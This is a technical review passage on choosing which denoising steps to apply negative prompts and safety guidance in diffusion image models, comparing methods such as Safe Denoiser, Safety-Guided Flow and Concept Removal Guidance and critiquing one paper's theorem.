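Evidence from ordinary guidance, which has no negative prompt, also favours leaving the opening steps alone. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) applied guidance only between two noise levels and used the plain positive prediction elsewhere. They found that guidance was harmful at high noise levels, because it pushed different runs towards a few similar compositions, and largely unnecessary at low ones.

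Their main test used models that generate pictures for the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. Here FID measures the distance from real pictures. The table gives each schedule's score at its own best guidance strength.

| Model | FID, guidance at every step | FID, guidance in an interval |
|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 1.68 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 1.40 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 2.40 |

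The best interval for EDM2-XXL covered only 6 of the 32 steps. For the same model, a noisier interval scored best on a second quality measure, so the best steps depend partly on what the tester measures.

For SDXL, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose the interval by looking at pictures. They applied guidance while the noise-to-signal ratio was between 5.42 and 0.28, or roughly steps 6 to 27 of 30 evenly spaced steps on Stable Diffusion's noise schedule. Starting sooner gave simpler layouts and oversaturated colours, and starting much later gave cluttered pictures. Ban and colleagues, who were solving a different problem, started only one step earlier.

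Limiting ordinary guidance to an interval of steps removes the amplification of the positive prompt in the early steps, which changes the picture even when no object needs removing. Delaying only the negative prompt keeps that amplification, so it is the better way to preserve an existing picture, unless that picture was made with an interval.

Several details of these experiments are useful for anyone searching for a window:

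- The noisier limit, where guidance starts, affected quality much more than the limit where it stops. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore suggest finding the start first, with guidance on until the end, and then the stop.
- The best interval for EDM2-S, expressed in noise levels, stayed the same when they halved or doubled the number of steps.
- Switching guidance on or off at one step at a time underestimated the harm, which seems to build up over consecutive steps.
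- Fading guidance in and out gave no better results than a plain switch.

Later work on schedules has nevertheless replaced the switch with curves. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, describe one earlier schedule that weakens guidance towards both ends of the run and another that uses an exponential decay. They then derive their own from a formula for the distribution of pictures that guided sampling produces. In that formula, the effect of guidance at each moment is multiplied by β(t), the rate at which training adds noise at timestep t. Because β(t) is largest at high noise, constant guidance gives the opening steps too much influence. Their schedule compensates:

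strength at t = 1 + C · (s − 1) · (1 − ᾱₜ) · √ᾱₜ / β(t)

Here, s is the nominal guidance scale and C is a constant. A strength of 1 means no amplification. Dividing by β(t) evens out the influence of the steps, √ᾱₜ gives more weight to steps at which more of the picture is visible, and 1 − ᾱₜ reduces guidance near the end, where errors in the predictions grow. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, Jiang and Ma found a better balance between variety and fidelity, and less oversaturation at high strengths.

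This schedule supports weak guidance at the start, but it would be a poor model for removing an object. With Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the extra guidance peaks around step 22 of 30 and reaches only about 16% of that peak at step 5 and 44% at step 11. A negative prompt that followed the same curve would be weak while it could still remove the object and strongest after the object had already formed.

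### A procedure for choosing the start and stop

The steps below are for a 30-step run. For other run lengths, match the timesteps.

1. Recreate the original picture with a deterministic sampler, the same seed and the empty text as the negative prompt. Keep the guidance scale unchanged from here on.
2. Start the negative prompt at step 5 (t = 833) and leave it on until the end.
3. If the object disappears, try later starts up to about step 11 (t = 633), and keep the latest one that removes it cleanly. Small details may allow an even later start, while style or weather may need an earlier one.
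4. If the object survives the start at step 5, try step 1, then more emphasis on the negative word. Both put the rest of the picture at greater risk.
5. With the start fixed, move the stop forward to step 15 (t = 500), and keep it there if the object stays away. Avoid windows that end within the first few steps, because reverse activation can add the object. If the result is in doubt, leave the negative prompt on longer, since the late steps change little else.
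6. Compare the result with the original outside the area of the object. If the object remains or too much else has changed, use a mask around the object or an ordinary inpainting tool.

A window chosen this way suits one picture. It should be tried on several prompts and seeds before it is used for other pictures, because even the tested window from step 5 to step 15 left the object in place in almost half of the runs that GPT-4V judged.

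## Choosing the steps when unsafe content must not appear

A negative prompt limited to steps 5 to 15 of 30 fails too often for a service that must not produce nude or violent images. Such a service also has less reason to delay the negative prompt, because it does not need to preserve the layout of an unsafe image.

Delaying suppression also lets requested unsafe content start to form, and in *Not All Steps Matter*, suppression during the first few steps alone produced most of the full effect. Several safety methods therefore act from the first step. The methods with the most evidence on timing push the picture away from example images instead of words.

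### Safe Denoiser: a window chosen by rule of thumb

*Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced Safe Denoiser, which needs no retraining. It steers the sampler away from a set of example images, called the negation set. For nudity, the set contained 515 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated and a nudity detector had flagged.

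The method starts from an exact identity. An ideal predicted clean image is the average of all the pictures that could lie behind the current noisy one. If p is the probability that the picture behind the noise is unsafe, then

overall average = (1 − p) · safe average + p · unsafe average

Solving for the safe average gives

safe average = overall average + p/(1 − p) · (overall average − unsafe average)

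The sampler should therefore push the prediction away from the unsafe average, with a strength equal to the odds that the picture is unsafe. That strength is 0.25 when the probability that the picture is unsafe is 20%, and 4 when it is 80%. With exact values at every step, the sampler would produce only safe pictures.

This formula does not restrict the push to early steps. At pure noise, p is the share of unsafe pictures among all the pictures the model could produce. If that share is 1%, the exact push starts at a strength of about 0.01 and grows only in runs that head towards unsafe content.

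Safe Denoiser limits its push to the early steps because it relies on approximations. Computing the odds exactly would require going through billions of training images, so it uses a constant multiplied by the closeness of the current image to the negation set. It estimates the unsafe average from the same few hundred examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the current image. Kim and colleagues found that late in the run this blend of examples acts as noise and damages details. They therefore apply the push only from t = 1000 to t = 780, the first 11 of 50 steps or about the first 7 of 30. They call this window a heuristic and justify it on the grounds that the early steps help set a picture's global structure.

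The short window reduces unsafe output. On 1,000 adversarial prompts from the MMA-Diffusion test set, which elicit nudity without naming it, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an attack success rate of 96.2%. Safe Denoiser alone lowered this to 63.3%. SAFREE, which finds unsafe words in a prompt and moves their text embeddings away from unsafe meanings, lowered it to 60.1%. Using both lowered it to 46.9%.

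The gains were smaller on a broader test with seven kinds of unsafe content and 3,000 example images. Adding Safe Denoiser to SAFREE lowered the average probability of an inappropriate image from 15.3% to 14.4%, but it rose slightly for illegal activity and shocking content.

The same study used other windows for other tasks. To remove Chihuahuas from a model of ImageNet categories, Kim and colleagues applied the push from t = 800 to t = 200 (steps 6 to 24 of 30). A classifier recognised none of the pictures generated for that category as Chihuahuas, down from 68%, but its accuracy on the other 999 categories fell from 76% to 14%. To reduce the share of women in generated faces, they applied the push at every step, which lowered the share from 64% to 56%. They did not compare windows within either task, but the Chihuahua result shows that guidance from example images can also remove a concept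 when it starts after the opening steps.

### Shielded Diffusion: pushes that fade without a schedule

Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Shielded Diffusion*, set no window at all. They wanted more varied pictures and fewer copies of training images. Their method surrounds each protected image with a shield, a ball of radius r. When the predicted clean image falls inside a shield, the sampler moves it straight out to the surface:

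push = (r / distance − 1) · (predicted clean image − protected image)

With a radius of 20 and a distance of 15, the push has length 5. Outside the shield it is zero.

In 452 runs, most of the pushes fell between t = 1.0 and t = 0.6, the first 12 of 30 steps. At t = 0.8, 40% of runs were still receiving a push, and at t = 0.6, 21% were. Once the pushes stopped, they often didn't return. But the timing depended on shield size. In a test with a radius 1.5 times larger, 43% of runs received pushes until the end.

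This pattern supports early guidance less than it seems to, because the first predicted clean images are vague averages. If the pictures for a prompt scatter independently around their average, the distance from the average to any one picture is about 71% of the distance between two finished pictures. An early prediction can so fall inside a shield that the finished picture would have missed anyway. The timing of the pushes shows when predictions come close to protected images, which is not necessarily when a push helps most.

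In the runs, an early push was enough to keep many trajectories outside the shields for the rest of denoising. The method also scales to large protected sets. When all 1.2 million ImageNet training images were protected, the share of generated pictures that came too close to one of them fell from 7.6% to 0.16%.

### Safety-Guided Flow: one rule for both methods

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference, tried to replace the rule of thumb with a theory. They measure how far a picture x lies from the N images yᵢ of the negation set with a function E, based on a statistical distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

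E(x) = constant − (2/N) · Σᵢ k(x, yᵢ), where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel k is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 for very different ones. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. E increases as x moves away from the negation set, and its steepest upward direction is

∇E(x) = (2/σ²) · Z · (x − weighted average of the yᵢ)

Z is the average kernel value, and images closer to x get more weight. At each step inside the guidance window, the sampler makes the update

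new prediction = predicted clean image + λ(t) · ∇E(predicted clean image)

The schedule λ(t) sets the strength and is zero outside the window. The paper also writes the rule as a velocity, with the same plus sign as in the update on the predicted clean image. Because t decreases during generation, the velocity version would move the picture towards the unsafe images, so an implementation should use the clean-image update.

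This push has the same direction as Safe Denoiser's, up to a scale factor. With a suitable σ, it can often also match the size of Shielded Diffusion's push at a given distance from a single protected image. But a shield switches itself off, whereas Safety-Guided Flow recalculates its bandwidth from the distance to nearby unsafe images, so the kernel widens as the picture moves away. According to the published code, doubling the distance to those images roughly halves the push, while with a fixed bandwidth it would cut the push about 4,000-fold. Pictures that are already safe therefore keep receiving a noticeable push, so this method particularly needs a stopping point.

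For the main comparison, Kim and colleagues used the window from t = 1.0 to t = 0.6 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of adversarial nudity prompts.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| SAFREE and Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% |
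| SAFREE and Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% |

Ring-A-Bell has only 79 prompts, so the gap between the last two rows there is about six pictures. On ordinary captions, Safety-Guided Flow barely changed image quality or the match between picture and text. Safe Denoiser used a shorter window, so Safety-Guided Flow's improvement over it could come from the new push, the longer window or both.

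### The theorem behind "earlier is better"

The 2026 paper borrows from control barrier functions, a tool for keeping robots out of forbidden areas, to explain why guidance should come early. Time s runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished picture). A function h measures safety and is positive for safe pictures, negative for unsafe ones and zero on the boundary. The picture changes under the model's own drift plus guidance of strength β(s).

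The theorem makes two assumptions about a layer around the boundary, where h lies between −δ and δ:

- Guidance of strength β raises h at a rate of at least μβ, where μ is a positive constant.
- The model's drift changes h at a rate no faster than L(s) · |h|, in either direction.

Let s_c be a deadline. The theorem states that h reaches the safety margin δ by the deadline if

w(0) · h(start) + μ · ∫ w(u) · β(u) du ≥ δ

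The integral runs from 0 to s_c, and the weight w(u) is e raised to the integral of L from u to s_c, so it is larger at earlier times. For example, if L is constant and w(0) = 4, guidance has a weight of 4 at the start, 2 halfway to the deadline and 1 at the deadline. Applying the same amount of guidance earlier therefore makes the condition easier to meet. Kim, Kim and Park summarize this on their conference poster for *Safety-Guided Flow (SGF)* as "Earlier guidance is provably better."

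The theorem is false as stated. Suppose there is no drift or guidance, and the run starts at h = δ/2, half the required margin. L is only an upper limit on the drift, so zero drift satisfies the assumption for any L. If L is chosen so that w(0) = 2, the left side of the condition is 2 · δ/2 + 0 = δ, so the condition holds and the theorem implies a margin of δ at the deadline. But h stays at δ/2 because there is no drift or guidance to change it.

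The mistake is in Kim and colleagues' proof in Appendix A, which uses a drift of at least +L · h, although the stated assumption guarantees only −L · |h|. The two bounds are equal on the unsafe side, where h is negative. On the safe side, the proof treats a limit on the drift's speed as a guarantee that the drift moves the picture further into safety.

Part of the result survives. For a picture that starts on the unsafe side of the layer and does not drift out of the layer on that side, the following condition guarantees that it is no longer unsafe at the deadline:

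w(0) · h(start) + μ · ∫ w(u) · β(u) du ≥ 0

While the picture is unsafe, early guidance counts for more, because unchecked drift may carry the picture further from the boundary. Once the picture is on the safe side, later guidance has more weight in the guaranteed bound, because the drift has less time to erode the margin it adds. In the example, the weights become 1/4 at the start, 1/2 halfway and 1 at the deadline.

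The full theorem holds if we also assume that the drift moves pictures on both sides of the boundary away from it at a rate of at least L · |h|. This assumption is plausible for a model whose pictures are developing into one kind or another, but the paper neither states nor tests it.

The theorem also requires the picture to be close to the boundary from the first step, but Kim and colleagues justify the limited drift by arguing that a picture reaches the unsafe region only near the end of the run. The case for stopping early depends on their unproven assumption that the unguided model keeps a safe picture safe after the deadline.

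The constant μ also limits how well the theorem applies to negative prompts, because it assumes that guidance is equally well aimed at every step. The delayed effect means that a text prompt is poorly aimed at first. Suppose that a prompt's aim improves linearly from 0 to 1 over the window while the weight falls from 4 to 1. The product of aim and weight then peaks about 72% of the way through. The reasoning that favours the first steps for well-aimed guidance can therefore favour later steps for a negative prompt.

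### Five windows tested three ways

The experiments deserve more weight than the theorem. Kim and colleagues ran SAFREE together with Safety-Guided Flow and compared five windows in each of three tests. In one test, they kept the strength λ the same in every window. In another, they kept the total strength the same, so longer windows had weaker guidance at each step. In the last, they moved a short window to later parts of the run.

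| Window from the start | Steps of 30 | λ, equal strength | λ, equal total | Window in the shifted test (λ = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.8 | 1–6 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.0 to 0.8 |
| 1.0 to 0.6 | 1–12 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.8 to 0.6 |
| 1.0 to 0.4 | 1–18 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.6 to 0.4 |
| 1.0 to 0.2 | 1–24 | 0.03 | 0.0075 | 0.4 to 0.2 |
| 1.0 to 0.05 | 1–28 | 0.03 | 0.0063 | 0.2 to 0.05 |

On all three prompt sets, the attack success rate was lowest for the window from 1.0 to 0.8 or from 1.0 to 0.6, and it rose when the window was longer or later. The paper shows these results in bar charts, and its text gives only their order. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the tests with Safe Denoiser, except on Ring-A-Bell with the longest window at equal strength.

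The shifted test is the best evidence that position matters, because it keeps the strength fixed and the length nearly fixed. With the sampler used here and Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, moving the predicted clean image by a fixed amount at any step between t = 1000 and t = 200 moves the final picture by about 12% to 21% of that amount, if later noise predictions stay the same. Late pushes of this kind therefore have no large arithmetical disadvantage, unlike the changes to the noise prediction described earlier, whose effects differ greatly between early and late steps. Late windows probably do worse because the network no longer builds a different picture around the change.

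In the equal-strength test, the longer window produced more unsafe pictures, even though it included all the guidance of the shorter one. The theorem doesn't predict this, since guidance after the deadline can't undo the progress made by then. Kim and colleagues suggest that prolonged guidance makes denoising unstable and leaves some pictures stuck in unsafe regions. Their example images show nudity returning as the window grows.

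The high strength may be part of the reason. The main comparison used λ = 0.0015 from 1.0 to 0.6, a total of 0.0006. The equal-total test used ten times that total, and the longest window in the equal-strength test used about 48 times as much. At the main comparison's gentler setting, a longer window might do no harm or might even help, but none of the three tests covers this.

A different task gave the opposite result. Kim and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 until it copied its training pictures, then used those pictures as the negation set, with λ = 0.03 throughout. The similarity column gives the 95th percentile of similarity between generated and training pictures, so lower values mean less copying. A lower FID means more realistic pictures.

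| Window | Similarity to training pictures | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.437 | 41.19 |
| 1.0 to 0.8 | 0.338 | 32.44 |
| 1.0 to 0.6 | 0.328 | 35.66 |
| 1.0 to 0.4 | 0.334 | 36.97 |
| 1.0 to 0.2 | 0.324 | 40.35 |
| 1.0 to 0.05 | 0.317 | 43.07 |

The longest window prevented copying best but gave the worst picture quality. A window covering only the first fifth of the run lowered the similarity by 0.099, most of the longest window's 0.120. The paper's shorter summary of this experiment pairs the similarity of one window (0.328) with the FID of another (32.44), which makes early stopping look slightly better than it was.

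Guiding for the whole run also lowered quality in two other experiments. In a toy model with eight clusters of points, one of them forbidden, stopping guidance halfway brought the result about 7% closer to the target distribution than guiding throughout. When Kim and colleagues used the method to make Stable Diffusion 3's outputs more varied, stopping at t = 0.78 gave an FID of 31.8, compared with 36.8 for the full run.

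### Other safety methods

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, change the positive prompt instead of subtracting anything. Their method, PromptSan, either adjusts the embeddings of harmful words until a classifier accepts the prompt, or adds a learned suffix of 20 tokens. They tried switching to the cleaned prompt at different points of a 100-step run:

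- At the first step, it removed the nudity but cost some texture and colour.
- After 20 steps (t = 800, or step 6 of 30), it removed the nudity and kept more of the picture.
- After 40 steps or more (t = 600 or below, from step 12 of 30), it was too weak to remove the nudity fully.

This is the same order as in Ban and colleagues' tests, with a similar deadline. Xie and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about negative guidance, because they change the request itself and show example pictures without success rates.

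In diffusion transformers, a method can instead reduce the image's attention to risky words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for FLUX.1-dev in *What Concepts Lie Within?* Their method uses one preliminary denoising step to score each word of the prompt, so it can suppress risky words from the beginning. It then updates the scores throughout the 28 steps, giving each new measurement a weight of 0.2. After five updates, the first measurement still accounts for about a third of a word's score. On 100 sexual prompts, the number of unsafe detections fell to 46% of the unprotected model's, compared with 61% for the best earlier method.

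Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, adapt Safe Denoiser to language models that start from a fully masked text and fill in the words over many steps. They also use an early window, applying guidance from the start until a stopping point, and cite the results from image generation as their reason.

That transfer needs its own evidence. While every word is still masked, the text matches all the unsafe examples equally well, so the first push is away from their plain average and contains no information about the text that will emerge. Kim and colleagues also warn that their theory doesn't cover language models that make small changes at first and larger ones later. The comparison below omits this method because masked words have no noise level comparable to an image's.

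### The windows on one scale

The table assumes a 30-step run with evenly spaced steps, counted from the start. For flow models, it matches steps by the share of the run completed, not by noise level.

| Method and purpose | Timesteps t | Steps of 30 | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Denoiser, nudity and other unsafe content | 1000–780 | 1–7 | Rule of thumb |
| Safety-Guided Flow, nudity | 1000–800 or 1000–600 | 1–6 or 1–12 | Comparison of windows |
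| Shielded Diffusion, copies and repetition | mostly 1000–600 | mostly 1–12 | No window set; observed timing |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest preset | 1000–0 | 1–30 | Preset |
| Attention suppression in FLUX.1-dev | 1000–0 | 1–30 | Acts whenever it detects risky words |
| PromptSan, nudity | from 800 | from 6 | Example pictures |
| Negative prompt, one object | 833–500 | 5–15 | Lowest point of the U-shaped curve |
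| Safe Denoiser, one ImageNet category | 800–200 | 6–24 | No comparison of windows |
| Safe Denoiser, faces of women | 1000–0 | 1–30 | No comparison of windows |

The early and middle windows overlap, since steps 5 to 12 belong both to the window for negative prompts and to the longer of the two best windows for Safety-Guided Flow. They differ mainly in steps 1 to 4, where a negative prompt does almost nothing but guidance from example images seems valuable.

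The tests leave the first four steps largely unexamined. Every window in the equal-strength and equal-total tests begins at step 1. In the shifted test, the first alternative begins at t = 0.8, or step 6 of 30, and shares only the border step with the best window. Comparing a window from step 5 to step 12 with one from step 1 to step 12 would isolate the contribution of the first four steps.

### Why the best steps differ

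The most likely explanation is the source of the guidance. A negative prompt can't act on the unwanted object until it has begun to form. A negation set consists of finished pictures, so the sampler can compute a direction away from them at step 1, before the object begins to form. That direction is crude because it comes from comparing a blurry prediction with a blend of examples.

Indirect evidence supports this. Safe Denoiser reduced unsafe output when applied only during the first 7 steps, without any text-based safety method, whereas a negative prompt that stops after the first few steps can create the object it names. But the two results come from different generators, prompts and measures of success. No one has compared text and example images over the same ranges of steps in one model.

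The size of the target may matter too. Kim and colleagues chose an early window to prevent images that are harmful as a whole, because layout and style settle before small objects do. For example, in the 2026 study, with four versions of Munch's *The Scream* as the negation set, guidance from t = 1.0 to 0.8 was enough to keep the painting's style out of a picture of Barbie, and longer windows increasingly distorted the picture.

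Nudity doesn't clearly belong to either group. It affects pose and colour across the picture, but a detector may respond to one small region. The Chihuahua test also complicates the grouping, because it removed a picture's main subject using a window that began at step 6. To separate the effect of the target from the effect of the method, a test would have to use the same negation-set method against both a small object, such as glasses, and a whole scene.

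The studies also measure different outcomes. Ban and colleagues wanted to remove the object and leave the rest of the picture unchanged, so they had reason to avoid the first four steps. The attack success rate measures only how often a detector finds nudity, so a safe picture counts as a success for the defense even if its composition changes or it shows something else entirely.

Ban and colleagues' comparison supports part of this explanation, since guidance at every step removed more objects, while the shorter window usually stayed closer to the original image. This explains why a safety method can start early, but not why the early steps would be most effective or why adding later steps made Safety-Guided Flow less safe.

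SAFREE was on in every run of the 2026 window test, which also makes the result harder to interpret. When guidance from example images stopped at t = 0.8, the model was still working from a prompt with its unsafe meaning weakened. Without SAFREE, the original prompt could keep steering the image towards nudity, and a longer window might then be worthwhile. Safe Denoiser's result without SAFREE shows that early guidance can help on its own, but it covers only one window. Repeating the five windows without SAFREE would show whether a longer window helps, but Kim and colleagues do not report such a test.

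For now, the sensible settings depend on the method. A negative prompt used for safety should run from step 1 to the end, because that schedule removed the most objects and a changed layout does little harm when the goal is safety. Guidance from example images should also start at step 1, at low strength and with a text filter still running. The first setting to try is a stop between steps 6 and 12. Anyone who removes the filter or changes the strength should retest longer windows, because the evidence for stopping early comes from runs with both a filter and very strong guidance.

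## Letting the image in progress decide when guidance acts

A fixed window covers the same steps for every picture, but the step at which an unwanted concept forms depends on the prompt and the seed. Several methods therefore set the timing during the run, based on the noise predictions or the half-finished picture. Ideally, such a rule leaves harmless pictures alone and acts on the others before the unwanted concept has fully formed.

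### Weighting guidance by the odds

*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) traces a weakness of ordinary negative prompts to their constant strength. Let q(x) be how likely the model is to produce the noisy image x, and let p be the probability that x belongs to a picture with the unwanted concept. Guidance of constant strength λ aims to produce x with probability proportional to q(x)/p^λ. This ratio becomes very large where p is close to zero, so the push is strongest in regions unrelated to the concept.

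Koulischer and colleagues aim for q(x) · (1 − p) instead, which keeps each image in proportion to the chance that it is free of the concept. The guidance rule follows in four steps:

1. The sampler follows the gradient of the target's logarithm, which is ∇log q(x) + ∇log(1 − p).
2. By the chain rule, ∇log(1 − p) = −p/(1 − p) · ∇log p.
3. By Bayes' rule, ∇log p = ∇log q(x | unwanted) − ∇log q(x).
4. A noise prediction is such a gradient times a negative number that depends only on the step, so the same combination holds for noise predictions.

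The result is

guided prediction = ε(baseline) − λ₀ · p/(1 − p) · [ε(negative) − ε(baseline)]

The baseline is the model's ordinary prediction, which for text-to-image models is the prediction for the positive prompt. The derivation gives λ₀ = 1, and other values make the guidance stronger or weaker. The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds that the concept is present, which also appear in Safe Denoiser's exact identity.

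With λ₀ = 1, the weight is 0.01 when p = 0.01, 1 when p = 0.5 and 9 when p = 0.9. At step 1, noise hides the picture, so p equals the prior, the probability assigned to the concept before the run. If the prior is low, guidance therefore stays weak until the concept forms, which matches the delayed effect.

The agreement depends on a low prior. If an adversarial prompt produces nudity in 96% of runs, the correct value of p at step 1 is 0.96, and the weight starts at 24. The exact rule therefore delays guidance only for content that seldom appears, and it supports early guidance against content that the prompt requests.

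### Tracking the probability from step to step

The method needs no separate classifier to estimate p. At each step, the network predicts where the next noisy image should lie, once with the negative prompt and once without it. Call these positions μ(negative) and μ(baseline). After the sampler has produced the next image x, it updates the estimate:

new p = old p · exp[(‖x − μ(baseline)‖² − ‖x − μ(negative)‖²) / 2σ²]

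Here σ² is the variance of the noise the sampler adds in that step. The exponential is the ratio of two Gaussian likelihoods, so the update applies Bayes' rule one step at a time. An estimate of 0.10 rises to 0.27 if the squared distance to μ(negative) is smaller by 2σ², and drops to 0.04 if it is larger by the same amount.

The update works only with a sampler that adds fresh noise. Without guidance, a deterministic sampler's next step is exactly μ(baseline), so every step would count as evidence against the concept being present.

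Even with fresh noise, the evidence lowers p much more readily than it raises it. A network trained only on cats predicts badly when the picture is becoming a truck, so p falls sharply. When the picture is becoming a cat, both predictions are good and p hardly rises. Koulischer and colleagues therefore multiply the evidence by a "temperature" of about 0.2, add a small offset that raises p when the predictions agree, and keep p within fixed limits.

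The offset amounts to a prior that changes over time. The formula also divides the offset by 2σ², which shrinks as the image clears, so the built-in rise speeds up. Some of the late strengthening therefore comes from this setting rather than from detecting the concept.

### What Dynamic Negative Guidance achieved

Koulischer and colleagues first tested the rule on mixtures of one-dimensional bell curves, where they could calculate p exactly. The rule matched ordinary guidance towards the wanted curves, while constant negative guidance missed the target distribution.

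They then removed single classes from generators trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A second network, trained only on the class to be removed, supplied the negative prediction. They tested four classes from each dataset and compared the methods at settings that left few pictures of the removed class. For all eight classes, Dynamic Negative Guidance kept the remaining classes better balanced and gave a better FID than constant negative guidance or Safe Latent Diffusion.

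The ranking of the methods could change with weaker guidance. Safe Latent Diffusion had the better FID when the share of CIFAR-10 pictures showing airplanes had fallen from 10% to about 3%. Koulischer and colleagues also tuned the priors instead of measuring them. They set the prior to 0.25 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, although each class makes up about a tenth of its dataset.

The test on Stable Diffusion 2 used only five prompts, chosen because they tend to produce objects they don't name. One was an English breakfast, with "egg, sausage" as the negative prompt. Each prompt was also tested with an unrelated negative prompt, such as "the view of a skyline" for the breakfast, which ideally should change nothing. Koulischer and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the guided and unguided pictures were, then subtracted the similarity under the related negative prompt from the similarity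 under the unrelated one. A higher score means more selective guidance. Dynamic Negative Guidance averaged 0.052. The five scores for constant negative prompts average 0.012, although the paper reports 0.007.

The weight peaked at different moments for different prompts and runs, and earlier activation changed the picture more. For a prompt about a medieval feast, λ₀ was 27 and the prior 0.01, so guidance started at a weight of 0.27. It would pass 3.4, the strength of the constant negative prompt in the same comparison, once p exceeded 11%. (The two scales are not strictly comparable.)

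These results show that the rule can switch itself off when a negative prompt is irrelevant. Koulischer and colleagues did not check whether the objects were gone, so we can't tell from these results how well the rule removes them. They also tuned the settings separately for each prompt.

### Concept Removal Guidance: a threshold and a correction

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, presented at the ICML conference, replace the odds with a score for how strongly the concept is present. They start from the average of log p over the pictures that a prompt produces. Bayes' rule turns this average into a difference between two distances: how far the prompt's pictures are from pictures in general, and how far they are from pictures of the unwanted concept. Gaps between noise predictions provide an estimate of both. At a single step, the evidence is

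e = ‖ε(positive) − ε(empty)‖² − ‖ε(positive) − ε(negative)‖²

For one element with an empty prediction of 0.10, a positive prediction of 0.30 and a negative prediction of 0.25, e is 0.04 − 0.0025 = 0.0375. If the negative prediction is 0.10, the same as the empty one, e is 0. The evidence is therefore high when the prompt changes the prediction a lot and moves it close to the negative prediction.

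The presence score combines the current step with the past:

presence = (k/2) · e(current step) + weighted sum of e over earlier steps

If the score is at or below a threshold τ, the sampler leaves the prediction alone. If it is above τ, the method calculates the smallest change to the prediction that brings the score down to τ. That change subtracts the negative direction, ε(negative) − ε(empty), with the weight

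weight = (presence − τ) / (k · ‖ε(negative) − ε(empty)‖²)

For example, if the presence score is 50, τ = 30, k = 16 and the negative direction has length 1, the weight is 20/16 = 1.25 and the corrected score is 50 − 16 × 1.25 = 30. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply the weight by 1.8 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 because this removes concepts more reliably. In this example, that raises the weight to 2.25 and lowers the score to 14, so the correction is no longer the smallest one that meets the threshold.

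Guidance can turn on at any step, including the first, and turn off when the score falls. Choi and colleagues do not report the guidance strength at each step, so it is unclear which steps received most of the guidance in their tests.

They compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps. The middle columns give attack success rates on adversarial nudity prompts. FID measures how much images generated from ordinary captions differ from the unprotected model's.

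| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | – |
| Constant negative prompt | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 51.7 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 56.0 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.1 |

Concept Removal Guidance was safest on two of the three sets and changed ordinary pictures least. Violence was harder to remove. On three sets of violent prompts, attacks succeeded 25% to 30% of the time against Concept Removal Guidance, 35% to 40% against Dynamic Negative Guidance, and 63% to 76% against a constant negative prompt. Both adaptive methods took 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 3.2 for the constant prompt, because they need a third noise prediction at each step.

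The threshold τ controls how much the method changes harmless pictures. Lowering τ from 45 to 0 reduced attack success on MMA-Diffusion from 21.4% to 7.9% but raised the FID from 31 to 52. With τ at 0, the method was still much safer than a constant negative prompt but altered harmless pictures about as much, so its gentler effect at other settings comes from intervening less.

### The objection to odds

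Choi and colleagues object that p/(1 − p) is unstable when p is close to 1. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the weight from 19 to 99, so a small error in the estimate can ruin a picture. Capping the weight limits the damage, but the choice of cap affects safety. When they lowered the cap from 100 to 75, attack success on MMA-Diffusion rose from 13.9% to 26.4%, which implies that some weights exceeded 75.

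They also argue that p has no clear meaning for open-ended text. "Not a cat" is well defined when a model has ten classes, but "not nudity" covers an endless variety of pictures. In their tests, p usually stayed moderate and the guidance was negligible until they raised the temperature. The two complaints are compatible because the same formula gives almost no guidance at one setting and extreme weights at another.

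At a temperature of 0.5, raising λ₀ from 1 to 10 increased attack success on P4D from 51.7% to 64.2%. This may be because a stronger push moves the image away from μ(negative), which lowers p and so weakens the guidance in later steps.

The comparison between the two methods also depends on tuning. The table uses a temperature of 1.5 for Dynamic Negative Guidance. Raising it to 2.0 cut attack success rates to 12.6% on P4D, 7.0% on UnlearnDiff and 7.9% on MMA-Diffusion, while FID rose only from 56.0 to 57.3. At that setting, the safety gap is smaller than in the table, and Dynamic Negative Guidance is clearly ahead on MMA-Diffusion, but the gap in side effects remains. Choi and colleagues also changed how the method combines the two prompts, because the original version brought little benefit in their tests.

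### Other evidence, other timing

SAFREE, the prompt filter that many safety methods build on, uses only the prompt to decide how long to act. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, compare the original text embedding with a version from which they have removed unsafe meanings. The filter stays on from step 1 through step

t′ = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cosine similarity), rounded to a whole number

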